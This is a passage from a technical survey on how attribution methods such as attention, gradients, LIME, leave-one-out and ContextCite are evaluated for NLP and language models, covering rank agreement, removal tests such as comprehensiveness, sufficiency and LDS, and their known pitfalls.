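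In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) pointed to these examples and noted that shuffling the weights had much more effect on the CNN questions than on classification. Their main objection is that the tests allow too much freedom. The average film review in the data has 179 tokens, and the model combines 179 numbers into one, so many sets of weights will give the same result. Jain and Wallace also chose new weights for each example separately, without showing that any trained model would produce them. The parts of a model that compute attention are trained together with the other parts, and detaching the weights from them removes the connection that made the weights a candidate explanation.

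Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete second models to reproduce the first model's predictions with different attention, using four classification tasks but no question-answering tasks. On film reviews, the second model was just as accurate, and its attention differed from the original by an average divergence of 0.41. The experiment confirmed that a trained model can make the same predictions with very different attention, although the differences were smaller than in the per-example search.

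Wiegreffe and Pinter also replaced attention with equal weights for all words. On two news datasets, this lowered F1, an accuracy score between 0 and 1, by less than 0.01. Shuffling attention can't show whether it explains a model's predictions if the model performs almost as well without it, so they excluded these datasets.

In a further test, they gave fixed word weights to a simple network that looks at each word in isolation. For film reviews, its F1 was 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.905 with the BiLSTM's attention and 0.700 with adversarial attention. The BiLSTM's attention evidently contains information about which words are useful for the task. But a word can be useful for the task even if the BiLSTM didn't rely on it, so the result is stronger evidence that the weights are useful than that they are faithful.

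The disagreement is partly about what counts as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter regard attention as one possible explanation, so finding another one doesn't refute it. They argue that if an explanation only has to be plausible, people should judge it. If it has to be faithful, they accept that it is a problem when a model can produce the same prediction with very different attention. They find the correlation results convincing.

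### Zeroing attention weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention identifies the vectors that matter to the attention layer itself, regardless of which words those vectors represent. They set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. Their models sorted texts into five or ten classes, such as topics or review ratings.

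Removing the vector with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. In 84% to 90% of cases in their main models, however, neither removal changed the decision. They therefore removed vectors one at a time in order of attention until the decision changed, and compared this with removing them in order of the gradient with respect to each attention weight. For every model with a recurrent or convolutional encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse.

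Without an encoder to mix information between words, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Jain and Wallace's correlations show the same pattern, but this test doesn't depend on agreement between two rankings. Serrano and Smith do not treat the gradient order as correct. Where it did better than attention, this shows only that a shorter list of decisive vectors existed than the one attention gave.

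Agreement might also depend on the type of task. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, tried to explain why some studies found attention interpretable and others did not. According to the review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), they concluded that attention is consistent with other importance measures when a model compares two texts, but unfaithful when it classifies a single one. Question answering involves two texts, a question and a passage, so attention should agree with other measures there, which doesn't fit well with the low correlations on CNN and bAbI.

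### Agreement on transformers

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that most of this debate concerned small recurrent classifiers with one attention layer. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), Neely, Schouten and colleagues repeated the comparison on a BiLSTM and on DistilBERT, a small transformer. They used two film-review datasets and three sentence-pair datasets, none of them for question answering. For each dataset, they trained three copies of each model and explained 500 predictions per copy. Their attention explanations used the raw weights for the BiLSTM and attention rollout for DistilBERT.

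They compared attention with LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of Shapley values. One of these, Grad-SHAP, builds on Integrated Gradients, and the other, Deep-SHAP, builds on DeepLIFT. The table gives the lowest and highest average tau across the five datasets:

| Methods compared | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and any of the other five | 0.01 to 0.32 | 0.05 to 0.27 |
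| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.11 to 0.29 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.25 to 0.87 | 0.05 to 0.22 |
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.65 to 0.97 | 0.39 to 0.55 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.58 to 0.87 | 0.45 to 0.60 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.22 to 0.81 | 0.04 to 0.18 |

Attention is the outlier on the BiLSTM, but on DistilBERT it agrees with the other methods about as well as they agree with each other, excluding the two pairs that share most of their calculation. Rejecting attention on DistilBERT for its low correlation with Integrated Gradients would mean rejecting LIME and DeepLIFT for the same reason.

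The last row is the most troubling because Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are meant to approximate the same Shapley values. Unless most of the words were nearly tied, at least one of the two methods must have approximated those values poorly on DistilBERT. Many other disagreements are harmless because the methods being compared measure different things.

Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using rank correlation to judge attention. One reason is the lack of agreement among all methods. Another is that rank correlation can be low even when heatmaps look alike. For one film review, most of the heatmaps highlight the word "technically", yet the average rank correlation (tau) between methods is 0.01. They also doubt that a single ideal ranking exists. If two words contradict each other, it is unclear which should rank higher, and a method may score lower for choosing differently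 from the standard.

The heatmap example is an argument against correlating full rankings, and measuring overlap among the top words would partly address it. The other two arguments apply to any measure of agreement. Neely and colleagues propose that people instead check whether explanations match their intuition for the task, possibly alongside other diagnostic tests. This proposal is less convincing because such a check measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

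### The disagreement problem in practice

Krishna and colleagues gave disagreement between attribution methods its usual name, "the disagreement problem", in 2022. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers then compared six methods on tables of personal data, news sentences and photographs, again without question answering.

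On a tabular dataset with seven features, the gradient methods split into two groups. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but agreement between the two groups was poor. One would expect this if the first group measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution.

For news sentences, which an LSTM sorted by topic, the comparison covered each method's top 11 words. Most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of these words in the same position. The plain gradient and gradient times input shared 61% of their top words, compared with about 25% for unrelated rankings. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was between 0.4 and 0.6, and KernelSHAP's was between 0.2 and 0.4.

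On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP scored large regions and had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels and had a rank correlation of 0.001. The size of the sources may explain some of this gap, but the methods differ too, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. It is still a reason not to compare agreement on sentences with agreement on tokens.

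Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people, about half of them academics, pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the times it was an option and gradient times input 7% of the times it was. Their reasons included the theory behind a method, its publication date and how well the result matched their intuition, few of which bear on whether the explanation was right for that prediction.

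The paper's most quoted figure is that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule for resolving disagreements or no idea how to resolve them. This figure is based on the 14 participants who said they met disagreements in their own work. Seven had a personal rule, such as using a favourite method, five had no way to decide, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The sample is enough to show that the problem exists, but too small to estimate how common each response is.

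The question-answering figures in these studies come from 2019 recurrent networks, and the transformer figures come from a small classifier. Neither set can be applied to a large language model that writes an answer from a supplied passage.

### What high and low agreement imply

Suppose that, for some purpose, one ranking of the words is correct. Let methods A and B order shares e_A and e_B of the word pairs wrongly, and let d be the share of pairs on which they differ from each other. Without ties, exactly one method is wrong on each pair where they differ, so

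e_A + e_B ≥ d and |e_A − e_B| ≤ d

where d = (1 − τ)/2. The published tau of 0.24 on CNN gives d = 0.38. Attention and the gradient must therefore have an average error of at least 19% between them. It could be 19% each, or one of them could be perfect and the other wrong on 38% of pairs. The correlation is the same in both cases.

Two methods that agree closely have similar error rates, but those rates can be low or high. On film reviews, Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP had a tau of 0.94 for the BiLSTM, so d is 0.03 and their error rates can differ by at most three percentage points. Running the second method therefore adds little, which is useful to know if one of them needs much less compute. This holds only for the model tested, since the same two methods had a tau of just 0.55 on DistilBERT.

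Agreement with leave-one-out has a clearer meaning than agreement with attention, because leave-one-out scores are measured effects. A method that closely matches these scores predicts what happens when someone deletes one source at a time, without the computation needed to run each deletion. Like leave-one-out, it can also give duplicated evidence low scores, because deleting one copy leaves the other in place.

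## Testing a ranking by removing input

Leave-one-out scores measure the effect of removing a single source. Removal tests apply the same idea to a whole ranking. The evaluator removes the sources that a method ranks highest, reruns the model and measures how far the target score falls. A large fall suggests that the method found what the answer depended on.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency, top-k drop and LDS

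DeYoung and colleagues named the two most common measures in 2020, when they introduced ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text models. Let f(x) be the probability of the model's original answer given the full input x, and let T be the k sources that an attribution ranks highest:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without T)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(T alone)

A good attribution has high comprehensiveness, because the answer becomes improbable without T, and low sufficiency, because T alone makes the answer almost as probable as the full input does. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) reverses the sign of sufficiency because it is confusing for a low score to be good.

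In the bridge passage, removing sentence 3 lowers the probability of "Bern" from 0.90 to 0.05, so its comprehensiveness is 0.85. If sentence 3 alone gives "Bern" a probability of 0.50, its sufficiency is 0.40. The sentence is then nearly indispensable but not enough on its own. Removing sentences 2 and 3 together lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.03, so their comprehensiveness is 0.87. If those two sentences alone give 0.93, because the rival city in sentence 4 is gone, their sufficiency is −0.03.

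To avoid depending on one k, researchers average over several. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) does this for comprehensiveness. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, remove the L sources one after another, from the highest-ranked to the lowest:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σₗ [f(x) − f(x without the top l)], for l = 0 to L

A ranking gets a larger area if the probability falls early. Ranking sentence 3 before sentence 2 gives a first fall of 0.85, and the reverse order gives 0.45. If the rest of the ranking is the same, the two areas differ by 0.40/6, or about 0.07.

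For generated answers, Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the top-k drop, which is comprehensiveness on the log scale:

top-k drop = log p(R | x) − log p(R | x without T)

where R is the model's original response. The leave-one-out ranking of the bridge passage starts with sentences 3 and 2. Its top-1 drop is ln 0.90 − ln 0.05 = 2.89, and its top-2 drop is ln 0.90 − ln 0.03 = 3.40. A method that ranked sentence 2 first and sentence 3 second would have a top-1 drop of only 0.69 but the same top-2 drop, because the order within the top k makes no difference.

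The top-k drop also ignores everything below the top k. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores at once. One removes random sets of sources m times and records the probability of the response each time. For each ablation, the attribution's prediction is the sum of the scores of the sources that remain. LDS is Spearman's rho between the two lists:

LDS = ρ( [f(v₁), …, f(vₘ)], [Σ τᵢ over v₁, …, Σ τᵢ over vₘ] )

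where vⱼ is the set of sources left in the j-th ablation and τᵢ is the score of source i. Take the four ablations of the bridge passage that vary only sentences 2 and 3. The probabilities were 0.90 with both, 0.45 with sentence 3 only, 0.05 with sentence 2 only and 0.03 with neither. Leaving out the constant share of the other sentences, the leave-one-out scores predict 3.58, 2.89, 0.69 and 0. The order is the same, so LDS is 1. An attribution that gave sentence 2 a score of 2 and sentence 3 a score of 1 would predict 3, 1, 2 and 0, which still has an LDS of 0.8. With so few sources, even a reversed ranking does well, so an LDS is hard to interpret without the score of a random attribution.

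These measures are still commonly used. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares attributions on six language models using comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a deletion curve, but with only seven prompts.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

When half the words are removed from a passage, a model trained on whole passages may become less confident because the evidence is gone or because the input is unlike its training data. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They remove the top-ranked features from the entire dataset, train a new model on what is left and measure how much accuracy it loses. Incomplete inputs are then normal for the new model, but Hsia and colleagues object that it is not the model the ranking was meant to explain.

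Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that for one trained model the cause of a drop is clear, since only the input changed. The problem they see is where the new output comes from. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then tests an attribution by replacing the word with BERT's mask symbol. Every test now depends on the prediction for a bare mask symbol, which never occurred in the training data, so that prediction reflects the random starting weights and the designer's settings. People expect an attribution to show what the model learned from data, but this one partly shows the effect of those weights and settings.

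Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing the same random tokens from two classification datasets. The model lost the least accuracy when they blocked attention to the tokens or replaced them with mask symbols. Compared with the better of these two methods, deleting the tokens lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more, and setting their embeddings to zero lowered it by up to 10.5 points more. Averaging over replacement words proposed by BERT often lowered accuracy by more than 10 points. The BERT result is odd because filled-in text ought to look the most natural. The new words may have added evidence of their own, in which case the loss of accuracy doesn't only reflect how unnatural the input looks. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) found no difference between removing and masking words in models with different kinds of pretraining, so the effect may depend on the set-up.

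Their own remedy is to train the model on ablated inputs from the start. They add a copy of each training input with at least half of its tokens removed at random, and keep the original label. Over six datasets, this lowered accuracy on intact inputs by an average of 0.7 points. It raised accuracy on ablated inputs by up to 22.9 points, and the method of removing tokens then made almost no difference.

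The table gives comprehensiveness in percentage points, before and after this change, on two question-answering datasets. In BoolQ, the model answers yes/no questions about a paragraph, and in MultiRC it judges whether a proposed answer is correct. Hase and colleagues removed tokens from the passage but not from the question. Random search tries up to 1,000 random selections of tokens and keeps the best one. Local search improves its selections step by step within the same limit.

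| Method | BoolQ, standard | BoolQ, trained on ablations | MultiRC, standard | MultiRC, trained on ablations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 16.8 | 12.2 | 15.5 | 11.8 |
| LIME | 52.0 | 36.3 | 39.8 | 28.6 |
| Random search | 55.8 | 31.6 | 35.3 | 22.2 |
| Local search | 72.8 | 47.8 | 40.0 | 27.0 |

Every score fell by 24% to 43%. Hase and colleagues take this as evidence that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the scores. Alternatively, the new models may have learned to make better use of whatever text remained. LIME scores far higher than Integrated Gradients with both the standard and new models, but some smaller gaps reverse. On BoolQ, for example, random search scores higher than LIME with the standard model and lower with the new one. The remedy doesn't help someone who has to explain a finished model, and Hase and colleagues don't claim that it removes all influence of the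 random starting weights.

Hsia and colleagues showed that a model's behaviour on ablated inputs can be entirely unrelated to its behaviour on intact ones. They put a detector in front of a BERT model for BoolQ to identify whether an input was intact, contained only the top 10% of tokens, or lacked exactly those tokens. Intact inputs went to the original model, so predictions on them did not change. For the other two kinds, the system returned whichever probability would give the best score. The comprehensiveness of Integrated Gradients rose from 0.03 to 0.73, and that of randomly chosen tokens from 0.01 to 0.65. Such a model would not arise by accident, so ordinary scores need not be wrong. But comparing scores across models is unsafe, because two models can agree on every intact input and differ on the ablated ones.

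The problem is probably milder when a large language model reads a passage with a few sentences missing, because what remains is still ordinary text.

### Soft masks, and how many words they keep

Instead of removing a few tokens completely, one can damage every token a little. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, set some of the numbers in each token's embedding to zero at random. For soft sufficiency, each number survives with a probability equal to the token's attribution score, which has to lie between 0 and 1. For soft comprehensiveness, it survives with a probability of 1 minus the score. A token with a score of 0.75 therefore keeps about three quarters of its numbers in the first test and a quarter in the second. The measures then compare the effect with that of setting the entire input to zero:

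soft comprehensiveness = [f(x) − f(x′)] / [f(x) − f(0)]

soft sufficiency = [f(x′) − f(0)] / [f(x) − f(0)]

Here x′ is the damaged input, and a rise in probability above f(x) counts as no change. High values are good for both measures.

Zhao and Aletras checked how often each measure scored a real attribution higher than a random one. On four datasets, soft comprehensiveness did so in 53% of cases and ordinary comprehensiveness in 39%. For sufficiency, the figures were 46% and 35%. Soft masking was better in 16 of 18 comparisons, but one of the exceptions was sufficiency on MultiRC. These rates are low for a choice between two options. Ties may partly explain this, because many attributions can score exactly zero and a tie doesn't count as a success. Even so, a measure that scores the real attribution higher only about half the time can't determine which of two similarly good attributions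 is better. Soft masking, like ordinary removal, also gives the model unfamiliar inputs, because the model never sees partly erased embeddings in training.

Soft masking also introduced a new bias, which Huang and Chan identified in January 2026. They used a version for language models that keeps or erases each token's whole embedding and measures the change in the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The expected number of words kept is the sum of the scores, so a method that gives higher scores keeps more text. On film reviews with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters, random scores kept 80 words on average, most gradient methods kept about 20, and Value Zeroing, a perturbation method that erases one token's representation at a time, kept 8. Random scores had a soft sufficiency of 0.132, higher than attention (0.052), the gradient methods (0.086 to 0.089) and Value Zeroing (0.032).

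Their correction raises all the scores of an attribution to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of tokens. Suppose one method scores three words 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04, and another scores them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The first keeps 1.10 words on average and the second 1.60, although the second list is just the square root of the first. After the correction both methods have identical scores at every π. Huang and Chan vary π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes a parallel correction to ordinary removal tests. It compares explanations made of single tokens, pairs and longer spans, and adjusts how many it selects so that each type removes the same number of tokens.

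The table shows the corrected results on BoolQ for the Llama model and for Mistral 7B. ReAGent replaces words with the help of a second language model, and Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines attention and gradients. Comprehensiveness can exceed 1 because partly erasing the input sometimes changes the output more than erasing all of it.

| Method | Llama, sufficiency | Llama, comprehensiveness | Mistral, sufficiency | Mistral, comprehensiveness |
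|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 0.337 | 1.574 | 0.360 | 0.471 |
| Plain gradient | 0.384 | 2.221 | 0.356 | 0.498 |
| Gradient times input | 0.381 | 2.195 | 0.357 | 0.491 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.357 | 2.153 | 0.352 | 0.474 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.342 | 1.557 | 0.367 | 0.468 |
| ReAGent | 0.310 | 1.901 | 0.407 | 0.475 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.345 | 2.398 | 0.367 | 0.497 |
| Random scores | 0.291 | 1.888 | 0.312 | 0.403 |

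Random scores now come last in three of the four columns, as they should. On Llama, gradients did better than attention and Value Zeroing, which both fell below random scores on comprehensiveness. On Mistral, the differences are small and the order changes. Average sufficiency over BoolQ and four other datasets is nearly the same for attention, gradients and Value Zeroing, ranging from 0.493 to 0.505 on Llama and from 0.458 to 0.467 on Mistral. Random scores average 0.427 on Llama and 0.365 on Mistral.

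Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but its lead on Llama comes entirely from BoolQ, where the values are several times larger than elsewhere. On the other four datasets, it averages 0.550, behind Value Zeroing (0.568) and attention (0.567). Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers Grad-ELLM uses separately for each dataset and model, using the same measures. On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, last-layer attention had the best average sufficiency and almost matched Grad-ELLM on comprehensiveness. On BoolQ, random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM on comprehensiveness.

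More seriously, the methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. Most people use an attribution to find the few words that matter, which corresponds to lower values of π, where the methods had no measurable advantage. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods rank the top words wrongly or the models need more context to respond sensibly.

The measured effect also depends on whether the attention weights can change when the input is damaged. In a variant of the test, Huang and Chan kept the attention weights from the intact input, so only the content of the damaged tokens changed. Most gradient methods then had higher average sufficiency than attention on both smaller models. A word can receive a lot of attention even when its content has little effect on the output.

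### Removal methods in removal tests

Some attribution methods calculate the same quantity that the test measures. The top-1 drop of a ranking is the fall in the target score after removing its first source, which is that source's leave-one-out score. Leave-one-out ranks the source with the largest score first, so no other method can have a higher top-1 drop if the test uses the same ablation and target score. In the bridge passage, the maximum is 2.89, and a method reaches it only by ranking sentence 3 first. Zhou and Shah prove a similar result for the rank correlation between attribution scores and the effects of single deletions, where leave-one-out gets a 1 by definition.

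Leave-one-out is guaranteed to find the largest drop only when one sentence is removed (k = 1). If the passage states Maillart's birthplace twice, leave-one-out gives both copies a low score and ranks sentences 2 and 1 highest. If removing those two lowers the probability of "Bern" from 0.90 to 0.44, the top-2 drop in log probability is 0.72. A method that ranked the two birthplace sentences highest would get a drop of 2.89.

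Huang and Chan suggest that Value Zeroing should in theory be the upper limit in deletion tests that measure changes in probability, because it measures the effect of erasing a token, but this reasoning holds only for single tokens. Their deletion test removed tokens in steps of 5% and counted changed answers. Value Zeroing had the best average on Llama, but on BoolQ it scored 0.249, below all the gradient methods (0.285 to 0.296).

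Linear surrogates have a similar advantage on LDS. Their coefficients are chosen to predict the effects of random ablations, and LDS measures how well scores predict those effects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues state that ablations supply the ground truth for both training and evaluating their attention-based method, AT2. They describe a surrogate fitted to enough ablations of the same example as "an oracle of sorts". Because the test uses new ablations, it can still show that a surrogate was fitted to too few ablations or that the model's behaviour is far from linear. It also shows whether a method that needs less compute can match the surrogate. But a gap between a surrogate and attention weights on LDS arises partly because only the surrogate had ablation results to learn from.

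If high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency really define a good attribution, one could skip the attribution methods and search for the ranking with the best scores. Zhou and Shah did this on film-review sentences of 19 words on average. Their search kept the 100 most promising partial rankings at each step:

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
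| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Gradient norm | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

They feared that the search would find deletions that merely exploit the model's weaknesses, but they found no strong evidence that it did, and the search's rankings also did well on tests with a known answer. They recommend using the search as an attribution method in its own right. Hase and colleagues found that even random search had better sufficiency than LIME in nine of ten comparisons. A method's score on these measures therefore depends partly on how many deletions it has already tried, so a gradient method, which tries none, is at a disadvantage.

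Removal tests also miss one kind of error that removal methods make. When the model can answer from memory, the leave-one-out score and the measured drop are both low, so the test shows no error. Trinh and colleagues raise this objection to both top-k drop and LDS, and propose measures based on correct answers instead. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports the same problem with generated biographies. Removing the selected sentences had a limited effect for every method tested, which the paper attributes to the model's ability to write plausible text from memory.

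### Scores with the wrong sign

Removing sentence 4 of the bridge passage raises the probability of "Bern" from 0.90 to 0.95, but if an attention map highlights that sentence, a reader will take it as a reason for the answer.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, count such errors. They take the source with the largest score in absolute value, remove it and record the change in confidence:

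ΔC = f(x) − f(x without the top source)

If the score and ΔC have opposite signs, the attribution fails on that example. For sentence 4, ΔC is −0.05, so a positive score would be a failure. The results are averages over three ways of removing a source, as Hase and colleagues recommend.

Much of the evidence comes from models that answer questions about images. On VQA 2.0, a large dataset of such questions, the region with the most attention lowered the model's confidence in its own answer in 40% of cases. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient reduced that rate to 6%. Using only the gradient's sign gave 27%, and using only its size gave 25%, so both contributed.

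The usual measures did not detect the problem. On two image models, raw attention failed in about 40% of cases, yet its sufficiency was at least as good as that of attention times gradient. For one of these models, Liu and colleagues compared examples with and without failures on GQA, another image dataset, and found almost the same distribution of sufficiency scores. They suggest that the measures remove so many sources at once that a wrong sign on the top-ranked source has no noticeable effect on the overall score.

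On average across two transformer models that answered questions about images, raw attention failed in 45% of cases and random scores in 47%. Integrated Gradients failed in 42%. The best method, which combines attention with gradients in every layer, failed in 21%. In simpler models, failures also became more common as the number of layers increased.

One could object that the test treats attention weights as positive when they have no sign and so don't indicate direction, though this is fair to the way people read attention maps. The test also ignores size, so a rise in confidence of 0.001 counts as much as one of 0.5. Because the test removes one piece of input at a time, exact leave-one-out can never fail it if both use the same ablation and target score.

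### Three logic traps

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, describe three mistakes in judging attribution methods. One is using an attribution method as the standard for judging others. They argue that every removal test does this, because measuring what happens when the top-ranked words are removed is itself a way of scoring those words. A method's result then depends on how similar the method is to the test.

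To demonstrate this, they compared three methods on film reviews. Leave-one-out deletes a word. Marg replaces it with words that BERT considers likely in that place. HEDGE scores a stretch of text by covering everything else with padding symbols. The table gives the AOPC of each method under three versions of the test:

| Method | Delete top words | Replace top words using BERT | Pad unimportant words |
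|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best on the version of the test that resembles its own calculation. The first two columns show this more clearly because they differ only in the type of removal. The third also changes which words are removed, which makes it closer to a sufficiency test, so a different top method there is less surprising.

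Ju and colleagues conclude that nobody should use removal tests to compare attribution methods, because no type of removal is the correct one. For that reason, a single removal test cannot establish which method is the most faithful. But their conclusion goes too far for someone who has a particular removal in mind. A developer who wants to shorten prompts by deleting sentences needs to know which method best predicts the effect of deleting sentences, and can find out by testing the methods with exactly that removal.

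A mismatch with human annotations doesn't prove that an attribution is wrong, because a model may not reason as people do. Ju and colleagues trained a BERT model on RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about English texts, where it reached 65.7% accuracy. When they replaced every question with an empty string, the model gave the same answer in 64.0% of cases, although each question has four options. A person would mark the question as essential, but a faithful attribution for this model might give it a low score. The experiment is also a removal test, so it doesn't show that the model ignored the question when it was present.

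The remaining trap is to blame the attribution method for a model's instability. Several papers called a method unreliable because replacing a few words in a text with synonyms changed the attribution but not the prediction. Ju and colleagues reply that the model's reasoning may have changed as well. They built a classifier that first selects about 20% of the words in a film review and then decides from those words alone, so the words it used are known. After they changed 10% of the words, 32% of the reviews had a version with the same prediction but no selected words in common with the original, even when synonyms counted as the same word. With 20% of the words changed, the figure was 51%. A changed attribution can therefore accurately reflect a change in the model's reasoning. To tell an unreliable method from an unstable model, Ju and colleagues suggest testing attribution methods on models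 trained to resist such changes and leaving out low-confidence predictions.

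## Comparisons on language models that answer from supplied text

Since 2024, researchers have used removal tests to compare attribution methods on language models that answer from documents, usually treating each sentence as a source. They have tested only open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, all from early 2025 or before.

### ContextCite against simpler methods

ContextCite fits a linear surrogate to random ablations of the supplied text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed the method to work with as few as 32 ablations. It has four steps:

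1. Keep or delete each sentence at random, with equal probability.
2. Run the model on the remaining text and compute p, the probability of the original response.
3. Convert p to log-odds, g = ln[p/(1 − p)]. Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, whereas log-odds can take any value, which suits a linear model.
4. After n repetitions, find the sentence weights w and the constant b that minimize

(1/2n) Σⱼ [gⱼ − b − Σᵢ wᵢvᵢⱼ]² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

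where vᵢⱼ is 1 if the j-th ablation kept sentence i and 0 if it did not. The weights are the attribution scores. The last term, with λ = 0.01, penalizes large weights and pushes small ones to exactly zero.

Without this penalty, 32 ablations could not determine the weights of a text with 98 sentences, because infinitely many lists of weights would fit the results perfectly. The penalty solves the problem if only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested that condition by deleting single sentences and counting how many deletions changed the probability of a statement by at least a factor of two. The number was usually small, even for long texts. In theory, the required number of ablations grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

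The main comparison covered Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. TyDi QA pairs a question with a whole Wikipedia article, which has 166 sentences on average. HotpotQA supplies several short documents, with 42 sentences in total, and its questions require facts from more than one of them. The third dataset consists of news articles to summarize. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explained each sentence of a response separately and measured the LDS and the top-k drop for k = 1, 3 and 5.

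With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat average attention, the gradient norm, leave-one-out and a measure of how similar each sentence is to the response. More ablations could improve it further. It also beat the other methods on Mistral 7B and, in a smaller test, on Llama-3-70B. In one HotpotQA example, Llama-3-8B was asked to name an artist who had worked with the band King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. ContextCite's four highest-scoring sentences covered both conditions, with similar scores of 1.46 to 1.82.

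Average attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini, and the paper does not explain why. Attention rollout, which traces attention through the layers, was less effective than average attention, possibly because it is biased towards the first tokens of a chat model's prompt.

ContextCite also found more influential sentences than KernelSHAP, especially with few ablations. ContextCite gives all ablations equal weight, while KernelSHAP does not. When the sources were single words from DROP, a dataset of questions that require counting or arithmetic, ContextCite still matched or beat the other methods, but its linear datamodeling score (LDS) was lower than with sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that the linear model does less well with words because a statement may depend on many words at once, and because words depend on each other more strongly than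 sentences do.

They also expect the linear model to fail when many sentences contain the same fact, because the response then changes only if all of them are missing. If a text states a fact five times, a random ablation has a 1/32 chance of deleting all five copies. A set of 32 ablations therefore contains one such case on average, and about 36% of sets contain none. In those sets, at least one copy always remains, so ContextCite has no data from which to infer that the fact matters.

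ContextCite can also fail on statements that follow from earlier ones. Suppose a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second statement depends on the supplied text only through the first, which stays in place during every ablation, so ContextCite may find no source for it. The attribution graphs of Walker and Ewetz address this case by passing the score of an earlier generated sentence back to that sentence's sources.

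### Recovering leave-one-out scores on 70-billion-parameter models

Leave-one-out takes a lot of computation on a large model. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) treated the leave-one-out scores of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B as the correct attribution and looked for ways to approximate them with less computation.

They first used a statistical test to identify outliers, the sentences with unusually high leave-one-out scores. They then measured how near the top each method ranked those sentences. For example, if sentences 3 and 2 of the bridge passage are the outliers, a method might rank sentence 3 first, sentence 1 second and sentence 2 third. Precision is 1 at the first outlier, because every sentence ranked so far is an outlier, and 2/3 at the second, because two of the three are. The average precision is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. Averaging this over all questions gives the mean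 average precision (mAP), where 1 is perfect.

Liu and colleagues used about 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QASPER. SQuAD 2.0 contains reading-comprehension questions on Wikipedia articles, which they cut to ten paragraphs. QASPER contains questions about research papers, and its sources were paragraphs. Average prompt length ranged from 1,249 tokens on HotpotQA to 4,116 on QASPER.

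AttriBoT combines several shortcuts:

- **Caching.** The text before a deleted sentence is the same as in the original run, so the model can reuse its intermediate results. In theory this halves the computation, and in practice it made scoring 1.6 times as fast.
- **Paragraphs first.** One deletes whole paragraphs and then examines single sentences only in the paragraphs with the highest scores. On HotpotQA, a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
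- **A smaller model.** A small model from the same family computes how probable the large model's response is with and without each sentence. For Llama 70B, the scores of an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with the large model's, and those of a 1-billion-parameter model 0.88.
- **Preselection.** The small model selects candidates and the large model scores only those. The ten sentences that Llama 8B ranked highest included 85% of the large model's outliers.

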